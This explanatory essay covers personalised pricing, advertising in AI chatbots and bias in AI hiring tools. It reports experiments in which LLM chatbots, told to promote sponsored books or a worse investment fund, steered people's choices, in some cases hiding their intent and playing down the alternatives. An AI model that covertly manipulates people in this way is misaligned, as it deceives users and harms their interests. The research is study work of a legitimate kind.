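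A personalised price influences a shopper's judgement when the shop uses it to tell her something. If the website shows her £12 crossed out and "£10, just for you", while most people pay £7, she may wrongly believe she is getting a bargain. This deceives her whether or not the shop used her data to choose the £10. A harder case is a shop that raises the price of a train ticket because she seems to be in a hurry. The shop exploits her need, but if she must travel today, she makes no mistake in paying.

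Discounts combine the two effects. In the earlier tent example, person A will probably buy anyway, while person B is more likely to be swayed by an advert. If vouchers work the same way, a shop that targets uplift sends one to B. The voucher gives B a better option and also prompts her to buy. A pays the full price because she was already keen, and she never learns about the voucher. A shop could do this without setting a personal price, and many people would call it ordinary marketing.

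A shopper in a street market can overhear what other customers pay, but an online shopper usually sees only her own price, so she can't tell whether to wait, haggle or shop elsewhere. If the law made shops disclose when a price is personalised, she would learn that the company had used her data, but to judge the offer she would also need to know what other people were paying.

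## Chatbots that recommend products

When a shopper searches an online shop for a desk lamp, the shop decides the order of the lamps, manufacturers write the descriptions and other customers write the reviews. If she asks a chatbot instead, one system chooses which lamps to mention, describes them and compares them. Zac and Gal point out in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that shoppers could previously decide how much weight to give each source. A bias in the chatbot can affect every step of the decision, and the shopper has less to check it against.

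### What conversation adds to a ranked list

Suppose the shopper wants to spend £20 on a lamp. The chatbot asks what it is for, and she says she sews in the evenings. It recommends a £45 lamp with a magnifier. When she hesitates over the price, it mentions eye strain, and once she agrees, it suggests a sewing box too. A ranked list could put the £45 lamp first and show her what other customers bought with it, but it could not find out why she hesitated or respond. An honest assistant could use the same questions to find her a better lamp, so the technique alone doesn't show whose interests the chatbot serves.

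A chatbot can also turn almost any stated taste into a reason to buy the product it is promoting. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a chatbot that favoured one of them. One participant liked fantasy and crime, but the chatbot was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It first conceded that the other novel, *Kafka on the Shore*, was closer to fantasy, then suggested that it was exciting to try something different. When the participant agreed, the chatbot cited their "adventurous spirit" as a reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*.

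### Which assistants carry adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Adults on the free and low-cost Go plans may see adverts, but subscribers to more expensive plans do not. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

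The adverts are labelled and normally appear below ChatGPT's answer. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate system chooses them using the current conversation, the advertisers' bids and, if the user allows it, past chats and saved memories. Osmundson (2026) reports that an LLM uses several messages to infer what the user wants before the system runs an auction (*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI does not place adverts near conversations about health or politics.

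In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also maintains that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Even if it is true, an advert directly below a comparison of lamps could affect the user's decision. OpenAI promotes this timing to advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), where it says that adverts can reach people while they are using ChatGPT to set their criteria and explain their constraints.

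In September 2026, OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advert can ask an AI agent sponsored by the business about the product. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that these conversations are labelled as advertising and are separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The article also describes a new feature that adapts the text of an advert to the conversation.

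Google puts adverts in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that answers questions in prose. In October 2026 it announced that it was expanding them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google promises to label the adverts "Sponsored". It also told advertisers that AI Mode searches are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, which gives it more information for choosing an advert. In the United States, adverts can also appear after later questions in the same conversation. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes carousels of sponsored phones and then phone cases in consecutive answers. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one answer for a retail shopper contained four sponsored placements.

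Google is also preparing to bring adverts to its Gemini app (Adegbola, 2026). Amazon, Walmart and Kroger already sell adverts inside their shopping assistants.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

OpenAI and Google describe adverts that appear beside an answer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of having the chatbot itself do the selling. In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, priced between about $3 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers made a random fifth of the books on display "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

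One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2 and showed the sponsored book first in each set of five. For one group, the chatbot described every book neutrally. For another, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. It did the same for a third group, but they were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the books. For the last group, the chatbot tried to hide that it was persuading them.

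| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
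| Persuasion with concealed intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on either the search page or the neutral chatbot, and the 4.4-point difference between the two could easily be chance. People enjoyed using the chatbots more than the search page, but they were no more confident that their book would suit them. When the chatbot actively tried to persuade people, the share choosing sponsored books was 34.4 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The five models did not differ significantly, so leading LLMs in general seem able to sell.

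### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also found that, when persuading openly, the chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books in glowing terms and rarely praised the others that way. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare, though about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others.

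Lavish praise did not predict which conversations would end in a sponsored choice, perhaps because nearly all of them contained it. The best predictor was hedging about the other books, such as adding caveats and warnings. With other tactics held constant, hedging was associated with a 20.9-point higher rate of sponsored choices, followed by flat, perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives (18.9 points) and personalisation, meaning connecting the sponsored book to what the reader had said (11.8 points). Because the models chose their own tactics, these associations do not show that the tactics caused the choices. A chatbot may, for example, have said less about the other books because the reader was already warming to a sponsored one.

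Concealed persuasion worked less well, partly because the chatbots played down the alternatives less. When they tried to hide their intent, they described the other books more fully and used about half as much personalisation. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the gap in success between open and concealed persuasion. A company that wants to hide its chatbot's persuasion may therefore have to accept fewer sales. But concealed persuasion still led to nearly twice as many sponsored choices as the search page.

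The association with personalisation does not show that personalisation had an effect, because neither this experiment nor the others described here compared a chatbot that used readers' remarks with an equally persuasive one that ignored them. The experiments show that chatbots can sell products, but not how much of their success comes from tailoring.

### Noticing the pitch

Only 22.3% of the openly persuaded group said they had noticed any bias when the chatbot praised some books and disparaged others. Those who noticed identified the favoured books with 80.1% accuracy. The detection score in the table combines the two measures, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. Most people scored badly because they never suspected the chatbot.

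Labels and a warning raised the detection score to 35.1%. The survey asked about bias, so this score may leave out people who saw that a book was sponsored but didn't think this made the chatbot biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar.

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12-point reduction would remove only about a third of the effect of active persuasion. The researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison.

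A label on an ordinary advert marks the whole sales pitch, so a reader can skip it. The labels in the chat marked only the sponsored book, and they may have done so little because much of the selling was in the lukewarm remarks about its unlabelled rivals. The labels also didn't make the chatbots promote the sponsored books less, and some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This is a problem for disclosure rules that treat a label as enough.

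An earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues found a similar effect. They told their 528 British participants that the chatbot acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. After up to ten minutes of conversation, 70% chose *Norwegian Wood* if the chatbot favoured it, compared with 34% if it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*, a difference of 36 points. The difference was 45 points among the 39% who did not notice the steering, and 30 points among those who did. Nobody had to buy either book, but the result suggests that recognising a sales pitch gives only limited protection against it.

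### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar instead of the book, to test whether people valued the books they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again.

The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly changed in the search group. If about 35% of the persuasion groups had kept their book before, roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large in the group that had seen labels all along, so people seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

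Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people gave up sponsored books no more readily than books they had found by searching. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so many of them cannot have been very keen on it. The sponsored book was also a random one of the five that best matched the reader's request, and would usually suit her about as well as the other four. She had little reason to regret it even after learning about the steering. (Whether accepting a choice afterwards makes it one's own is a separate question.)

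Random sponsorship may have made the chatbots less effective than they would be in practice, since a real advertiser would promote each book to people likely to want it. But steering was probably easier in the experiment because the books were free to participants. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas someone spending $900 on a sofa can read reviews, visit a showroom or ask a friend.

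### When one option is worse for everyone

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg of the University of Bayreuth gave people a choice between two imaginary funds that tracked the same share index but charged different fees. The fund with the higher fee was a dominated option, meaning that it was worse than the other whatever happened. The researchers could therefore tell which choice was worse without knowing people's tastes. It is harder to say whether steering harms someone who is choosing a novel, because only the reader can judge which book is better for her.

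Each investor first decided how many of her 100 units of income to put into a fund in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The table shows what is left of each payment after both fees, before any growth in the index.

| Payment each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 | A |
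| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

The index then multiplies the figures for both funds by the same amount, so Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units and Fund B for larger ones, whether the index rises or falls. Cautious investors and gamblers may disagree about how much to invest, but both should want the higher return on whatever they invest. Picking the worse fund is therefore a mistake for anyone, and the researchers can count these mistakes without guessing investors' preferences.

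In an experiment in April and May 2026, some investors chose a fund without advice. Others first talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini and promoted a randomly selected fund. A third group talked to the chatbot presented as their bank's. A fourth group talked to another participant, who had to promote a fund and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted the worse one |
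|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The model gave the bad advice even though it could identify the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases when Greubel and colleagues asked it directly.

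The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this did not noticeably weaken the chatbot's influence. When it promoted the worse fund, the share of investors choosing the better one differed by 0.8 percentage points from the neutral chatbot's result, though given the standard error, the difference could be as large as about 9 points. But the disclosure was vague, because investors did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus. A disclosure such as "We earn more if you choose Fund A" might have worked better, because it would have given them a reason to check what the chatbot said about Fund A.

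Human advisers also influenced investors, but their effect was smaller than that of the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. A smaller group who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it. The chatbot and the untrained advisers sent similar numbers of messages and used similar arguments, though the chatbot's messages were longer. An LLM rated the chatbot's side of the conversations as more persuasive, but it was GPT-5 mini, the same model as the chatbot, and may have favoured its own style.

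The investors had little to lose. Given the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who paid in 45 units per period about 4p, and someone who paid in 100 units about 6p. Many people would not check the arithmetic to save a few pence. Real savers have more reason to check, but those who don't may lose far more, because small differences in annual fees add up over thirty years. This matters in practice because 43% of British retail investors in a survey that Greubel and colleagues cite said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

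Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also studied bad choices, but used their own judgement of which options were harmful. Their 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about purchases and personal problems. In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim. For a neutral chatbot, the paper gives 35.8% in the abstract but 28.3% in the results, so the exact size of the effect is unclear. Giving the chatbot established psychological tactics did not increase harmful switches. Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

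### What ordinary assistants do

In these experiments, researchers gave the chatbots something to promote, which OpenAI says it doesn't do with ChatGPT's answers. If so, its current adverts are closer to the neutral chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where placing sponsored books first had little effect, than to the persuasive one. Sponsored Agents are closer to the version with persuasion and labels, but a user who has clicked on an advert knows she is talking to a seller's agent and may already want the product. No published experiment appears to have tested how Sponsored Agents affect purchases.

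A chatbot can also raise spending when nobody has told it to sell. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT customised to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. The ordinary assistants raised spending compared with search, and the customised version raised it most, by more than €1 on average.

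Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to what the chatbots recommended. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. People who used the chatbots reported less trust and found the task harder than those who searched, so greater trust doesn't seem to explain the extra spending. An LLM may recommend famous brands simply because it was trained on text that mentions them often, without any plan by OpenAI or Google.

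Unlike the experiments by Werner and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues, this one used real money, but the sums were small and each person made only one purchase. Regular customers might learn that the assistant tends to recommend expensive products and allow for it, or they might come to rely on it and stop comparing prices, and single sessions can't show which is more common.

It is also unclear whether the people who spent more got better products. Their purchases had no higher Amazon ratings than those of people who searched, and Zac and Gal conclude that the AI raised spending without improving quality. But star ratings are a rough measure. One of the chatbots told a customer that a more expensive black T-shirt lasts longer, and ratings can't show whether that is true.

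## How job adverts and candidate scores decide who is considered

Hiring software can keep someone from getting a job without persuading her of anything, whereas a chatbot that promotes an expensive lamp has to persuade a shopper who can refuse. Suppose a haulage firm advertises online for a payroll clerk, 500 people apply, and software ranks them by score. The recruiter opens the top 25 applications and chooses interviewees from those. The other 475 applicants have no chance of the job, and neither do people who would have applied but never saw the advert.

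### Who sees the advert

The firm might ask a platform to show the advert to all adults within twenty miles. Delivery optimisation then narrows this audience to the people the platform predicts will respond. If women have clicked on payroll adverts more often than men, the platform may show this one mostly to women, even though the firm didn't ask for that.

In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of Facebook adverts with identical targeting to isolate the platform's effect on who saw them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and adverts for lumber jobs reached one that was about 90% male.

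*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) ran adverts for real jobs on Facebook and LinkedIn to test whether a platform could defend showing them unevenly to men and women by saying it was finding the people most likely to be qualified. After allowing for differences in qualifications, Facebook's delivery still differed significantly by gender, while LinkedIn's did not.

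Meta changed its system after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, and voluntarily extended the change to adverts for jobs and credit. The system now compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. Suppose men and women in the payroll advert's audience normally see equal numbers of adverts, but 60% of this advert's showings go to women and 40% to men. The system adds the two differences from an equal split and halves the total: ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. The system raises or lowers the firm's bids for particular users to narrow the gap.

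In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same adverts with and without this adjustment. It narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this because it measures the balance between groups, not how many people the advert reaches. If an advert that used to reach 6,000 women and 4,000 men now reaches 4,000 of each, the gap has closed only because fewer women see it. The settlement also counts showings instead of people, so a platform could improve its figures by showing the advert to the same men several times. Imana and colleagues found that a simpler method, splitting the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. The settlement's targets and outside checks covered only housing adverts,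 so Meta did not have to prove that its system worked for job adverts.

### From CV to score

Once people have applied, the software parses each CV into fields such as employers, dates and skills. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows. If the software reads straight across a two-column CV, it may attach the wrong dates to a job and record eight years of payroll work as two.

The software then compares the fields with the job description. A simple system counts matching keywords, so an applicant who wrote "wages" where the firm wrote "payroll" may lose points. Other systems turn both texts into vectors, as advertising systems do with customers and adverts, or ask an LLM to score the match. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, an American company that has offered several such features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class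 Action* (2026), one compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well the whole application matches the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants who might suit the job. Each employer decides which features to switch on.

Some systems barely use the CV. The recruitment technology company pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in pymetrics' database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like people who already had the job, but it didn't directly measure whether the applicant could do it.

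The employer must also set a cutoff. pymetrics used a fixed threshold, recommending anyone who scored above 0.5 out of 1, and about 58% of applications passed. The haulage firm selects by rank instead, so an applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

Suppose the 500 scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The cutoff is then about 76. An applicant with 78 points would come about 18th, and the recruiter would read her CV. If a parsing mistake lowered her score by two points, she would come about 27th and the recruiter would not see her CV. The same mistake would move someone in the middle of the list down about 40 places, but he would not have been considered anyway.

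### Names and writing style

An LLM may also respond to details irrelevant to the job. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different groups on otherwise identical CVs and used three language models to match them with job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests, and female-associated names in only 11%.

In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction when they gave chatbot models realistic details about the employer and told them to be selective. Where gaps appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the instructions, so an employer can't assume that a test of one system applies to another, or even to the same system with a new prompt.

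LLMs also tend to prefer their own writing. Researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before LLMs were common, and had nine LLMs write new opening summaries from the rest of each CV. Each LLM then compared its own summary of a person with the human-written one and chose the stronger. After the researchers controlled for features such as length and tone, the five larger models had a self-preference of between 67% and 82%. A self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own summary in about 91 pairs out of 100 and the human one in nine, because the figure is the difference between the two probabilities.

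To check whether the LLMs simply wrote better summaries, the researchers had people compare some of the pairs. The three models tested this way still chose their own summaries when the human raters preferred the original, though only three raters judged each type of comparison, so the check was limited. The models were much less consistent when choosing between their own summaries and those of other LLMs. GPT-4o, for example, tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, which suggests that part of the effect is a general preference for LLM writing.

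To test how this could affect a shortlist, the researchers had three of the models choose four CVs from ten. The ten were five people's own CVs and the model's rewrites of them. Across 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on real vacancies, because the competing CVs described the same people. Among 500 real applicants, differences in experience would often outweigh differences in style. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Employers can reduce the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text lowered its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Combining its vote with those of two small models that had little self-preference lowered the figure to 30%.

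### The four-fifths comparison

An employer can check for bias against a group by comparing selection rates. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 21/30 = 0.70. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a possible sign of discrimination if the difference is also statistically significant. This difference just passes the usual significance test with 200 men and 200 women, but not with 100 of each. A ratio below four-fifths can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

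The ratio depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the 500 payroll applicants come from two groups of 250, the software scores one group three points higher on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10.

| Applications the recruiter opens | From the higher-scoring group | From the lower-scoring group | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 250 | 140 | 110 | 0.79 | Yes |
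| Top 25 | 16 | 9 | 0.56 | No |

The same three-point gap does much more damage when the recruiter opens only 25 applications, but it is also harder to prove because so few people get through. Combining data from two identical vacancies would be enough to make the result for 25 applications statistically significant.

However, combining vacancies can also hide discrimination. If one job selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another selects 20 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the combined ratio is 1.0, though each job has a ratio of 0.67. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in the records of pymetrics, which had scored 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from white candidates, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6%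 of individual positions failed the comparison for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

pymetrics had tried to remove such disparities when it built each model, so passing a test before launch does not guarantee equal treatment of the people who actually apply. The true number of failures may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions with too little data.

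The four-fifths comparison also covers only people who applied. If the platform shows the payroll advert to hardly any men and only 20 men apply, the firm can still get a ratio of 1.0 by selecting 30% of them and 30% of the 480 women. The ratio also doesn't show whether the score predicts who would be good at payroll, since a system that picked applicants at random would tend to do very well on the comparison.

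### Rejected everywhere

An applicant who fails to get one payroll job can apply for another, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote in 2021 that applicants "might find themselves locked out of the market" if every employer relied on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that they were describing a common concern without explicitly endorsing it. According to the paper, people shut out in this way would have a reasonable complaint against the whole arrangement only if a practical, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people.

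The pymetrics records offer some of the first real evidence. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer, so an applicant who scored low with one employer would get the same low score from another using the same model. Few applicants were scored by the same model twice, but pymetrics kept people's game results for 330 days and reused them, and its models often weighted them in similar ways. If four systems each independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people would fail all four (0.42<sup>4</sup> = 0.031). Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% failed all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. The observed rates were also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position.

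Some of this excess may have nothing to do with shared software. Employers deciding separately will often reject the same weak candidate, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there followed the pattern expected if each company decided independently. But the researchers had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removes the main reason separate employers would agree. The comparison therefore can't show how often human recruiters would all turn down the same real person.

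Applying more widely does help. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant would have got recommendations from 52 of them. To bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions related to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

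### Losing an option without knowing it

Like a personalised price, a low score doesn't affect the payroll applicant's reasoning, but it removes one of the jobs she could have had. This doesn't make the score manipulative or necessarily wrong. A recruiter with time to read only 25 of 500 applications has to leave 475 unread, whether she chooses them by score or by order of arrival.

On Raz's account, autonomy requires adequate options, not every option, so a single unread application does little harm to it. But someone whom the same system rejects at every suitable employer in town may no longer have adequate options. She would also struggle to do anything about it. A shopper can scroll past a recommended lamp she dislikes, but an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the software misread her dates, a recruiter preferred somebody else, or no software was used.

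This lack of information is now central to a lawsuit against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some of the rejections allegedly came within hours. He sued in February 2023, and the case now includes claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

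The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. She also accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly given it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law as well. Under this ruling, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct in California, even towards applicants who live elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

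In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. She reasoned that the same evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting that evidence. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its customers' applicant data because the customers own it, and its internal bias tests because they were part of its lawyers' advice (CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026)). Comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants requires their ages. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

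The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the group bringing the age claims. To belong to that group, people must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and the company argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority. Workday may be right, but rejected applicants have no obvious way to find out whether those features were used on them.

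Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at any employer. In 2024, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's system and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Comparing success rates would be more useful, but the plaintiffs would need the employers' records to do it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

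## How AI recommendations sway recruiters and change applicants' behaviour

The recruiter at the haulage firm opens 25 applications for the payroll job, and the software shows a score beside each one. She can ignore the scores and decides whom to interview. This is human review, in which a person sees an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. Some laws require it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 report that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. How well the review protects applicants depends on how much the score influences the recruiter. Applicants may also describe themselves differently if they expect software to assess them.

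### Why recruiters follow a score

If a recruiter would have given an application 60 out of 100 but the software shows 78, anchoring may lead her to settle on 70. Anchoring also affects how people rate television programmes. She may also rely on the score because it is the quickest thing to read when she has half an hour for 25 applications, or just over a minute for each.

A recruiter may also trust the software more than herself. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research that distinguishes using a tool to help one's own reasoning from "cognitive surrender", or adopting the software's judgement as one's own. Better software may make surrender more likely. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse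 than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, an effect Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

Disagreeing with a score can also take more effort than agreeing. The recruiter may have to explain why she interviewed someone with 61 points, whereas she can blame the score if someone with 78 turns out to be hopeless. No study appears to have directly tested how much this matters to recruiters. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with human resources (HR) and banking professionals by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines.

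### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people about 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. All the qualified candidates had men's names, and the CVs indicated race through names and membership of student and ethnic organisations.

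Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that favoured the white candidates.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
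| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference for either group without AI or with neutral AI, but when the AI was biased, they favoured whichever group it favoured.

The 90% figure is higher than the share of chosen candidates who were white, because participants who favoured white candidates still had to choose one of the others. The published estimates imply that, for well-paid jobs, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview without AI. When the AI recommended only white candidates, the chance rose to about 95% for each white candidate and fell to about 55% for each non-white candidate. A non-white candidate's chance was then about 0.58 times a white candidate's, well below four-fifths.

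The researchers simulated these recommendations rather than using an AI system. They based the moderate bias on tests of three language models and invented the severe bias to see how far people would follow it. The participants were Americans who took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies, rather than recruiters. They most often said they had a little experience of hiring or managing staff, and experience did not noticeably affect their choices.

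The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters would follow an AI's recommendations. Participants would never have to work with the people they chose, and in 345 of the original 2,300 trials they picked the unqualified candidate, so some were probably barely reading. The researchers excluded those trials. Because the other four candidates were about equally good, following the AI was also an easy way to break a tie. The results don't show that people would turn down a much better candidate on its advice.

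Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers sometimes use such tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking one first could lead people to select 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. None of the individual comparisons behind this trend was statistically significant. The trend also covered decisions made with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to AI in particular.

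Biased recommendations swayed even people who had a low opinion of the AI. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the share favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs was 44.6 percentage points lower when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that fitted a stereotype changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49 points. One possible explanation is that people are better at spotting a bias they already know about, though these analyses were exploratory.

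### When reviewers resist or correct the AI

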